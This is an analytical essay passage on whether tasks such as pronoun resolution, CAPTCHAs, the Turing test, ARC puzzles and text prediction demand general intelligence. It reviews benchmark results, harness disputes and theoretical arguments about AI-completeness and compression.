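4. They threw out up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided that each had a score of at least 75%.
5. They repeated this from the second step until a round removed fewer than 500.

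The classifiers were too simple to do much reasoning, so a question that most of them got right probably contained a giveaway. One question that the filter rejected was about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive and "ignored" is not, so matching the tone is enough to pick the balls. No single word reveals the answer, which is why people checking for word associations had accepted the question. In a question that the filter kept, Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the task is to work out who had less time to get ready for school.

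About 12,000 questions remained after filtering. People answered 94% of WinoGrande correctly, while the best model got 79.1%, or 59.4% with only a little training data. The same type of model, trained on WinoGrande, got 90.1% on the original schemas. Part of this 11-point gap exists because the filter removed questions that were easy for that type of model. But the new questions were no harder for people, so the gap is still decent evidence that shortcuts had inflated the earlier scores.

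Despite the filter, a model with additional training on common-sense questions had reached 91% on WinoGrande by 2021. Kocijan and colleagues point out that some shortcuts had survived, as in a question about whether the patient with bipolar disorder or the one with anxiety had "terrible nerves". They also cite Elazar and others, who found that scores dropped substantially after correcting for lax scoring, leftover clues and answers that might have leaked into the training text. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes another check, in which the two candidates in a sentence are swapped to see whether the system's answer changes with them, as it should.

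Kocijan and colleagues, who included Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that they had been wrong to think that solving Winograd schemas would show common sense or general intelligence. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to interpret pronouns because people use it to do so. They also noted that models that chose the right answer often could not identify the right explanation for it.

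If the claim is that any system that masters the task must have general intelligence, narrow models refuted it. The models that scored 90% were specially trained for pronoun questions and, in that form, were useful for little else. The prize required a score of at least 90% and no more than five points below people's. People scored about 92% on a large sample of the same schemas, so the models' score would have met that standard, although the contest would have used unpublished schemas.

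Davis's 2015 remark has held up better than the 2022 post-mortem might suggest. If it is read as a claim about methods, it is consistent with everything that has happened since. Statistical methods were enough to resolve pronouns, and the same methods, with larger networks and more text, later produced models that write programs and prove theorems. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), one of those models, GPT-4, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples.

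### Distorted digits and one funny photograph

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to keep programs out. Early ones asked visitors to type distorted letters or digits. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues, who named CAPTCHAs, argued in 2003 that the puzzles were useful whether or not programs could solve them. As long as programs failed, websites could tell people from machines, and if a program succeeded, someone had solved a hard problem in AI. "Hard" here meant only that experts had tried and failed to solve the problem, which is a much weaker claim than that it is AI-complete. Other sources did connect CAPTCHAs to AI-completeness, including Wikipedia's 2022 article, which said that AI-complete problems were beyond current technology without human help and gave CAPTCHAs as a use for this property.

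Levesque and colleagues had considered CAPTCHAs as a substitute for the Turing test and rejected them because they could imagine a program that learned from an enormous collection of distorted digits, did as well as people, and could do nothing else. In 2014 a team at Google reported something very close to this. The type of neural network the team used to read house numbers in street photographs could also read the hardest distorted text in Google's own CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy. This result refutes any claim that text CAPTCHAs require general intelligence.

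Reading digits is a small part of seeing, and in October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote an essay about how much more seeing involves. He discussed a photograph of Barack Obama and some colleagues in a corridor, where a man is weighing himself and Obama, behind him, has put a foot on the scale. Karpathy listed what a viewer must know to find this funny. Some of the people are only reflections in mirrors. The small white object on the floor is a scale, which measures force, so a foot on it raises the reading. The man can't see the foot and will soon be confused by his weight. The others can see it and are laughing at his coming confusion. The scene is funnier because presidents don't usually do this.

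Karpathy concluded that computer vision was very far from this ability, and suggested that a machine might need a body and years of experience in the world to acquire it. The ability is roughly what Shapiro meant by vision, if we take "interpreting" broadly enough.

Narrow vision systems improved quickly in the years after the essay, but mostly at naming and locating objects. A list of everything in the photograph ("man", "scale", "shoe", "mirror") doesn't explain the joke. Kocijan and colleagues describe a 2022 test, Winoground, that shows the difference with simpler images. One picture has plants around a lightbulb, another has a lightbulb around some plants, and the system must match each to its caption. Recognizing plants and lightbulbs doesn't help, because both captions contain the same words.

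General-purpose models that accept images became widely available in 2023, and they can explain a scene like Karpathy's, including why people are laughing. His photograph is now a poor test because the web is full of explanations of it, but the models can also explain jokes in unpublished pictures. These models have no bodies, so Karpathy's suggestion about embodiment was wrong, at least for still photographs. The broader claim that interpreting a scene takes general knowledge and reasoning fits the record so far, because no narrow system has done it.

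### Five minutes of conversation

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is which. Turing thought that if people could not tell them apart, they would have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. The game was supposed to be a broad test because the interrogator can bring up "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Yampolskiy later proposed the Turing test as the defining example of an AI-complete problem.

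Turing expected that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning.

Early conversation programs were narrow. ELIZA, a 1966 program, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and answering from templates, and some people thought it was a real psychotherapist. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest with human judges, ran until 2020 and never awarded its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). The annual winners relied heavily on canned small talk.

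The best experiment on the three-party version is by Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a human and a machine at once on a split screen, then judged which was human. The software delayed the machine's replies to imitate reading, thinking and typing. All the language models were told that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human. Some were also told to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. The figures below, from 1,023 games, are the percentages of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

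| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, in character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing's figure is equivalent to 30% in this table. ELIZA falls short of it, which shows that the interrogators weren't simply guessing. GPT-4.5 easily passes when it plays a character. Without a character, it passes among the online workers and just misses among the students. Machines therefore met Turing's standard about 25 years later than he predicted.

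The result is much less clear as evidence about intelligence. A perfect imitation of a person would be picked as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 was picked 73% of the time, so interrogators could detect a difference between it and people but usually misinterpreted it. They evidently had a mistaken idea of how machines talk, and some picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude and they thought an AI wouldn't be.

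The interrogators also asked few of the questions that were supposed to make the test broad. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human, and the instructions for the shy teenager told the model to hide most of its knowledge of the world.

Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, not intelligence as such. But they argue that superficial tricks alone can't explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This seems too strong, given that ELIZA managed it in 23% of games using only such tricks. They are more convincing when they say that the character instructions don't undermine the result, because the ability to play whatever part a few paragraphs describe is fairly general, and ELIZA doesn't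 have it.

Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried standard tricks for making a chatbot ignore its instructions. People who knew these methods, had an hour instead of five minutes and could win money would probably have done much better against GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen suggest that future experiments try longer tests, expert interrogators and payment.

Only general-purpose models have reached the level of conversation Turing named, so the evidence so far is compatible with the claim that conversation at that level requires general intelligence. The evidence refutes the claim that it requires *human-level* intelligence, because GPT-4.5 reached that level while performing well below people at many other tasks.

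### Why the hard part waited for general-purpose models

Narrow systems could do much of translation, vision and conversation years before general-purpose models existed. They translated routine sentences, read distorted digits and made small talk. Problems that require knowing how the world works mostly remained unsolved until general-purpose models arrived. Examples include recognizing that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen" and understanding a photo in which one man presses his foot on the scale while another weighs himself.

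This could be because those cases need breadth, or because nobody had much reason to build a narrow system for them once a general-purpose model could handle them. The record isn't enough to fully separate these explanations, but Winograd schemas are some evidence for the second, because researchers kept building specialized systems for that task. One scored 91% on WinoGrande in 2021, two years before GPT-4 scored 87.5%.

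However, that system was narrow only in its final training on common-sense questions. Its underlying network had first learned from a huge amount of text on every subject. Bar-Hillel thought a universal encyclopedia was impossible because he imagined people writing it for the machine. But people had already written most of it for each other, and a network could pick up much of what it needed by learning to fill in missing words.

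## A benchmark built to measure general intelligence: ARC from 2019 to 2026

The designers of Winograd schemas had wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as people to solve them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had been making this kind of mistake since the days of computer chess. Chollet, then at Google, proposed a benchmark meant to avoid it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). ARC has since had two successors, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models now score above 95% on all three versions.

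### Why skill can be bought

If a person plays excellent chess, we can infer that the person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that also work for other things. Chollet argued that we can't infer the same from a machine's skill, because its makers can produce that skill in two other ways. They can build in their own knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or add training data until the machine has seen something close to every situation it will meet.

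Chollet described a program, little more than a lookup table, to show how far data alone can go. It stores situations with good responses to them, and in a new situation it copies the response from the most similar stored one. Given unlimited data, the program could master any video game without learning anything useful for the next one. OpenAI Five, a real example, practiced the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

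Chollet concluded that no task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. This rejects almost every claim in the earlier case histories and leaves room for one exception. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which is roughly the average, over many tasks, of

difficulty of the new task ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

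"Difficulty" here means how far the task differs from anything the system has already seen. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

### A puzzle, and what Chollet thought solving it would show

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, each pair an input and an output that follow the same hidden rule. The solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, and gets credit only if every cell is right. In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. Here is a version squeezed into a single row, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

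| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | `. R . . . B .` | `. . . . R B .` |
| Second example | `B . . . . R .` | `B R . . . . .` |
| Test | `. . R R . . B` | ? |

In the first example, red moves three cells to the right, but that rule doesn't fit the second example. "Slide red toward blue until they touch" fits both. "Erase all the red, then put one red cell next to the blue" also fits both, and would give `. . . . . R B` for the test. Most people answer `. . . . R R B` and never consider the erasing rule, because they see two touching red cells as a single object and expect objects to keep their shape when they move.

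Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on assumptions like this one, which psychologists call core knowledge and believe people have from birth or soon after. These assumptions cover objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, but not language or facts about the world. Each of the 1,000 puzzles had its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 private, so that nobody could write solutions in advance.

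Chollet claimed that if a machine could solve the ARC puzzles as well as people, anyone could program it to do a wide range of tasks by showing it a few examples, and the range of things it could do "would be close to that of human cognition". That is very nearly a claim that mastering ARC requires general intelligence. But Chollet called it "highly speculative" and compared it to the hopes Allen Newell once had for chess. He also warned that the puzzles might have shortcuts, and that nobody had checked whether success at ARC predicts success at anything else.

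### ARC-AGI-1, o3 and the very small solvers

The puzzles remained difficult for AI for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private set by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. o3 was one of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He made no claim about AGI in the statement. By then Chollet had co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark and an annual contest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced a harder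 second version and promised to keep the contest's Grand Prize open until someone published an efficient solution that scored 85%.

Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Several general-purpose models reached 98.5% in 2026.

Some much smaller systems also did surprisingly well. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from the puzzles' example pairs, including those of the test puzzles, but not from the test answers. It also learned a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, which let it use what the puzzles had in common while keeping their rules separate. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles without training on any English text. The foundation gave its top paper prize for 2025 to similar work,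 on what its author called "tiny networks".

So a large minority of the puzzles do not require general intelligence, or even a general-purpose model. It is harder to say whether the rest do, because no tiny system has come close to human scores.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the colored grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two solved.

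The 2025 contest winner, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, scored 24.03% using a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the following year with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. It was about fifty times smaller than the previous year's winner and apparently better, though the comparison is loose because the public leaderboard and the final private ranking use different puzzles.

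In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. They take the result as a sign that symbolic programs can have some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. It could equally mean that some of the puzzles need very little fluid intelligence.

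The top contest entries were large and complex. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It is built on a general-purpose language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model independently write candidate programs for turning each input into its output, then test them on the examples. Another stage inspects the results and revises the answers. Frieder found no single component that explained the score.

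High scores also became harder to interpret because developers had found a way to practice for ARC, which Chollet had wanted to prevent. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with both early versions, whether or not anyone intended it. One clue is that Google's Gemini 3, when given a puzzle as plain numbers, referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are ARC's color codes, but the model's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colors.

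Chollet had warned in 2019 about gaining skill through practice in this way. The scores still have some value, since the private puzzles had rules the models hadn't seen. But nobody can calculate the denominator of Chollet's fraction for a large model, because nobody knows how much relevant practice it has had. Cost is easier to measure. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

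### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned in the earlier ones. To discourage practice, the foundation made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones.

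The score depends on how few actions the player takes. For each completed level it is

(human actions ÷ machine actions)²,

where the human figure comes from the middle performer among the testers who finished that level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as this person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A machine can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the human figure, but can't score above 100% for a game. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5, and a machine matches the human figure on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the third and gets no further. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 25%.

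The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score near 100% is well above typical human performance.

At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software that connected it to the games).

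### The dispute over harnesses

The foundation had planned to publish official scores without any special harness because it wanted to measure the machine's own insight. It had hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games and then tried them on other games. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without a harness. The harness that helped evidently contained a good deal of human insight into particular games.

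But the foundation's own plain setup also had a large effect on scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he considers settings fair if the developer didn't make them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it acceptable as long as they report the settings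 and cost.

The foundation has since tested some models both ways. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table gives scores on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. Most figures come from Faisal and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Fable's second score is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which appears to list the higher score for each model.

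| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns measure different abilities. A person in the standard harness would forget everything after each move and have to rely on their notes. The standard harness is therefore fair for comparing how well models take notes, but it is a poor test of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game. The adapter seems better for testing that, since it adds memory but no knowledge of the games.

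Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, correctly points out that many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Constantin adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. But the title goes too far, because the model mattered as well as the harness. GPT-5.6 reached only 38.3% with very similar settings in OpenAI's own test, which used easier games. With the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

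Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to the foundation, it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. This is impressive, and close to what the test was supposed to detect. But the comparison leaves out thinking, because only moves in the game count as actions. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $20 per game. The comparison also leaves out Astra's training. Because the games were private, Astra probably had not seen them before, but it may have trained on thousands of similar ones.

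The contest entries, which had to run offline on modest hardware, scored lower. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

### How the claims have fared

Chollet's 2019 speculation was that a human-level ARC solver would have about the same range as a person. The foundation's own results are strong evidence against this. If it were true, a model that solved the original puzzles as well as people do should have coped with simple games, and several did not:

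| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Some of these low scores would probably rise with a better harness, but GPT-5.6's improved score was still below OpenAI's estimate for an average person. Mastering ARC-AGI-1 does not require the full range of human ability, and Chollet was right to call the idea speculative.

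The weaker claim, that mastering ARC requires *some* general intelligence, fits the record so far. Every system known to have reached human scores is either a general-purpose model or a large system built around one. The small solvers' results refute only a much stricter claim, that a machine can't make real progress on ARC without general intelligence. But their scores have been climbing, so a narrow system may yet master the first version.

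ARC has a better record of detecting the arrival of reasoning models. Ordinary language models barely improved on it for four years, and then scores jumped. Reasoning models went on to be very useful for programming, which suggests that the jump reflected a real improvement in ability. Case and Danger argue that ARC was always meant to detect a bare minimum of fluid intelligence, not the arrival of AGI. Their account fits the foundation's recent caution better than it fits Chollet's 2019 paper or ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which calls ARC "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence".

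### ARC-AGI-4: refinement or moved criterion?

The foundation plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. The foundation argues that machines can now work through hard problems once someone has stated them formally. It cites two famous mathematical results that AI helped to prove in 2026, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers and one about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. It considers invention a separate ability that the existing versions don't test.

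There is a good case that this is honest refinement. In his 2019 paper, Chollet promised to add new puzzles and listed the lack of interaction as a weakness. He even suggested scoring a solver by how much feedback it needed, which is close to counting actions in a game. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and no set of small games could establish that. It published Astra's 99.9% promptly and did not claim that AGI had arrived. The foundation had written on its website in 2025 that "AGI remains unsolved," when the best models were still failing its newest test.

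The foundation chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so low scores at launch are guaranteed and are almost no evidence of how far away AGI is. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". Choosing tasks this way is sensible for guiding research, but it means that no score on any version could show that the gap had closed. The Grand Prize threshold stayed at 85%, but from 2025 contestants had to reach it on harder puzzles.

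Testing invention would also be a larger change than the move from puzzles to games. The first three versions tested how efficiently a system learns, and ordinary people could pass them without training. Few people have an important new idea, so the foundation will need tasks in which most people invent something, and a way to score inventions it didn't anticipate. It could answer much of the suspicion that the criteria get moved by publishing what a human-level score would show about general intelligence before any model takes the new test.

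## Theory: is predicting text as hard as general intelligence?

Until a machine has mastered a task, case histories and benchmarks can't test whether the task requires general intelligence. A proof could settle the question before then, so some researchers have tried to define AI-completeness exactly, and others have argued that perfect text prediction would amount to intelligence.

### What a proof of AI-completeness would need

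Complexity theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which are fast procedures that turn any case of one problem into a case of another. Suppose we want to find ten people at a party who are all strangers to one another, and we have a program that finds groups of ten who all know one another. We can swap "knows" and "doesn't know" for every pair of guests and run the program on the result. Any group it finds will be ten strangers, so the strangers problem is no harder than the acquaintances problem.

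For a problem to be NP-complete, every problem in NP must reduce to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Every problem in NP has a fast program for checking solutions, and Cook showed how to write the steps of any such program as a formula. Later proofs that other problems were NP-complete were easier because they only had to reduce Cook's problem to the new one.

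Yampolskiy's definition of AI-completeness has the same structure as NP-completeness, but replaces NP with the problems that people can solve. He imagined a "Human Oracle", a function that takes in text and can return any answer some human mind could give. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a fast procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. A problem is AI-hard if it is at least as hard as an AI-complete one, whether or not people can solve it. Yampolskiy's example of an AI-hard problem is programming, because assignments can include "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which nobody was known to be able to do.

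The Turing test was Yampolskiy's first example of an AI-complete problem. The interrogator can type a question posing any problem that the oracle can solve, and the machine has to answer with the solution. Yampolskiy then extended the argument to answering questions in general, and then to understanding speech, since software can read any written question aloud.

This proof nearly assumes its conclusion. Its test requires the machine to match the best human answer to every possible question, and a machine that could do that would be generally intelligent by definition. Such a machine would also lose Turing's actual game, because no single person can answer everything, so its answers would give it away. The test that language models have passed, five minutes of mostly small talk, is much easier, and nobody has reduced all other AI problems to it. Yampolskiy ruled out chess as AI-complete because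 a starting position on an ordinary board can encode only limited information, and the same reasoning rules out a five-minute conversation.

Cook's proof uses the checking program that comes with every NP problem. The Human Oracle has no equivalent, because nobody can write down how people solve problems. To prove that translation is AI-complete, someone would have to show how to turn a request for a bridge design into a passage whose translation contains the design, since even a perfect translation of the request itself is only the same request in another language. No one has proved that all intelligent tasks reduce to translation, vision or any other task much narrower than "answer whatever people can answer".

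Kristina Šekrst (2020), in the book chapter *AI-Completeness*, objected that AI-complete problems still have no complete mathematical formalization. Šekrst added that solving them might not show that the machine understands anything, though that question is more about its inner states than about the range of tasks it can do. Šekrst's more relevant point here is that NP-complete problems are hard to solve exactly, but people and programs often find good solutions, such as a short route through many cities that isn't quite the shortest. So even if a task were proven AI-complete, a narrow system might still do it very well.

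### Mahoney's argument from compression

Text prediction is a better candidate than translation, because we can put any question to a predictor by writing it down and asking what comes next. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, built an argument on this idea in 1999 and developed it over the next decade. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, gives the fullest version:

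1. Let P(s) be the probability that people produce a string of text s. "Roses are red" has a much higher probability than "roses are rod".
2. Anyone who can compute P can compress text as far as possible. Claude Shannon proved that the best code gives s a length of about log₂(1/P(s)) bits, so likely strings get short codes. Compressing text well therefore comes down to predicting it well.
3. Now take a question q and a possible answer a. The probability of the answer, given the question, is P(a|q) = P(qa)/P(q), where qa is the question followed by the answer.
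4. A machine that can compute P for every string can work out these probabilities and choose its answers accordingly. It then gives each answer exactly as often as people do, so a judge cannot tell it from a person.

The link in the second step works in practice through a method called arithmetic coding, which represents a text as a stretch of the line from 0 to 1. The first character narrows the line to a stretch as long as that character's predicted probability, and each later character narrows the stretch in proportion to its own probability. If three characters have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the last stretch is 1/16 of the line, and identifying it takes about four bits. The decompressor runs the same predictor to reconstruct the stretches and recover the characters in order.

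For the third step, suppose people produce a certain question q with probability 10⁻⁹, and q followed by "Blue" with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The machine should answer "Blue" 60% of the time. Because q can be the whole conversation so far, the machine's later answers will also fit its earlier ones.

Mahoney assumed that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, so they would answer any question the same way, and that the judge can use P to recognize an answer that differs from theirs. Mahoney argued that relaxing either assumption makes the test easier for the machine. If people differ, the judge will expect some variation and may excuse the machine's odd answers. If the judge fails to notice unlikely answers, they won't count against the machine.

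That is right, but it also means a machine can pass the Turing test without having P. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney pointed out that a machine can win by always choosing the most likely answer. Suppose people answer "How are you?" with "Fine" 60% of the time and "Not bad" 40% of the time. A machine that always answers "Fine" has the wrong distribution. But a judge who measures how surprising each answer is will find the machine less surprising than a person, because its answers average 0.74 bits and a person's average 0.97. Mahoney concluded that optimal compression is harder than the Turing test.

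One objection is that people are intelligent but can't compress text. Mahoney replied that people are good at the hard part, telling likely strings from unlikely ones, but fail at a part that is easy for computers, reproducing exactly the same probabilities when decoding. Another objection is that people learn some facts, such as the color of the sky, by looking. Mahoney answered that a blind person can learn this by being told, and that the same seems to be true of any knowledge that a written test can examine.

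The argument is sound for a perfect predictor. Given the opening of a conversation with a great mathematician, the machine would continue as the mathematician would, and the same goes for lawyers and poets. Such a machine would be generally intelligent in everything people do in writing. However, the premise contains most of the conclusion, since a machine that has P has all of people's verbal abilities by definition. Mahoney's version still improves on Yampolskiy's in one way, because we can measure how many bits a real machine needs and compare it with others.

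### From prediction to action

A predictor doesn't choose what to do. In 2000, Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, connected prediction to action with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. The agent and its environment take turns sending each other messages, and the environment also sends numerical rewards, whose total the agent tries to maximize. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It uses these programs to predict what would follow from each course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

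Finding a short program that reproduces a set of observations is a form of compression, so an ideal compressor would perform much of AIXI's computation, leaving only the planning. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of every possible set of data. Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps. Mahoney reports that it needs on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps. With a limit of only 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times *t*. AIXI shows that perfect prediction, together with exhaustive planning, would be enough for excellent decisions in any computable environment, but not that a good predictor of text will make good decisions.

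### What a small average error can hide

A nearly perfect predictor of text may be much less intelligent than a perfect one. Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is log₂(1/p) bits. Training reduces the average loss.

Suppose that 1% of tokens need hard reasoning, such as the key step in a proof. An ideal predictor gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in these places, and a model gives it 1/1000. On all the other tokens the model is as good as the ideal. It loses about 9.97 bits on each hard token where the ideal predictor loses 1, so its average loss is worse by

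0.01 × (9.97 − 1) ≈ 0.09 bits per token.

Another model could have the same average loss by giving *every* token about 6% less probability than the ideal, but the two models would have very different abilities. If a proof has three hard tokens, the second model gets all three right about one time in ten, and the first one time in a billion.

Training gives no special weight to the tokens that people care about. Ward A, a commenter on an essay by Yudkowsky, gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People would test a model on whether it predicts "Kenya" next, but in training that word counts for no more than "rainy" or "capital".

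Once a model has little left to gain on easy tokens, further drops in loss have to come from hard ones, and even small drops may bring large gains in ability. To know how much further the loss could fall, we would need the loss of an ideal predictor, which nobody can calculate. Mahoney gives the example of a file of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". The file can be described very briefly, but it looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Ordinary text could likewise contain patterns that nobody has found.

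*Perfect* text prediction therefore does require general intelligence, but it is nearly useless as a test because we could not recognize a perfect predictor if we had one. Mahoney proposed predicting text as well as a person does, a standard that people can check. He thought a program that met it on his benchmark, a gigabyte of Wikipedia, would have solved the problem of building a language model. But he wrote that it "is not known" whether the benchmark would lead to AI.

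### Can a predictor surpass the people it learns from?

In March 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it, he said. He argued that people's thoughts and feelings shape what they write, so a good predictor has to learn about those thoughts and feelings. It might then be able to predict what an imaginary person with far greater abilities would do.

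A 2017 experiment supports a modest version of this. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis, 2024) describes how Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network also learned to tell angry reviews from happy ones, because a reviewer's mood affects what comes next. But mood affects many characters in a review, so tracking it helps even a mediocre predictor, while the key step in a proof may affect only one token. Sutskever's claim therefore depends on how accurate a model must be to count as predicting "well".

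Sutskever did not claim that prediction alone would lead to AGI, and in the same interview he thought it quite likely that AGI would take a somewhat different form. In a later interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than one who practiced for 100 hours and did well.

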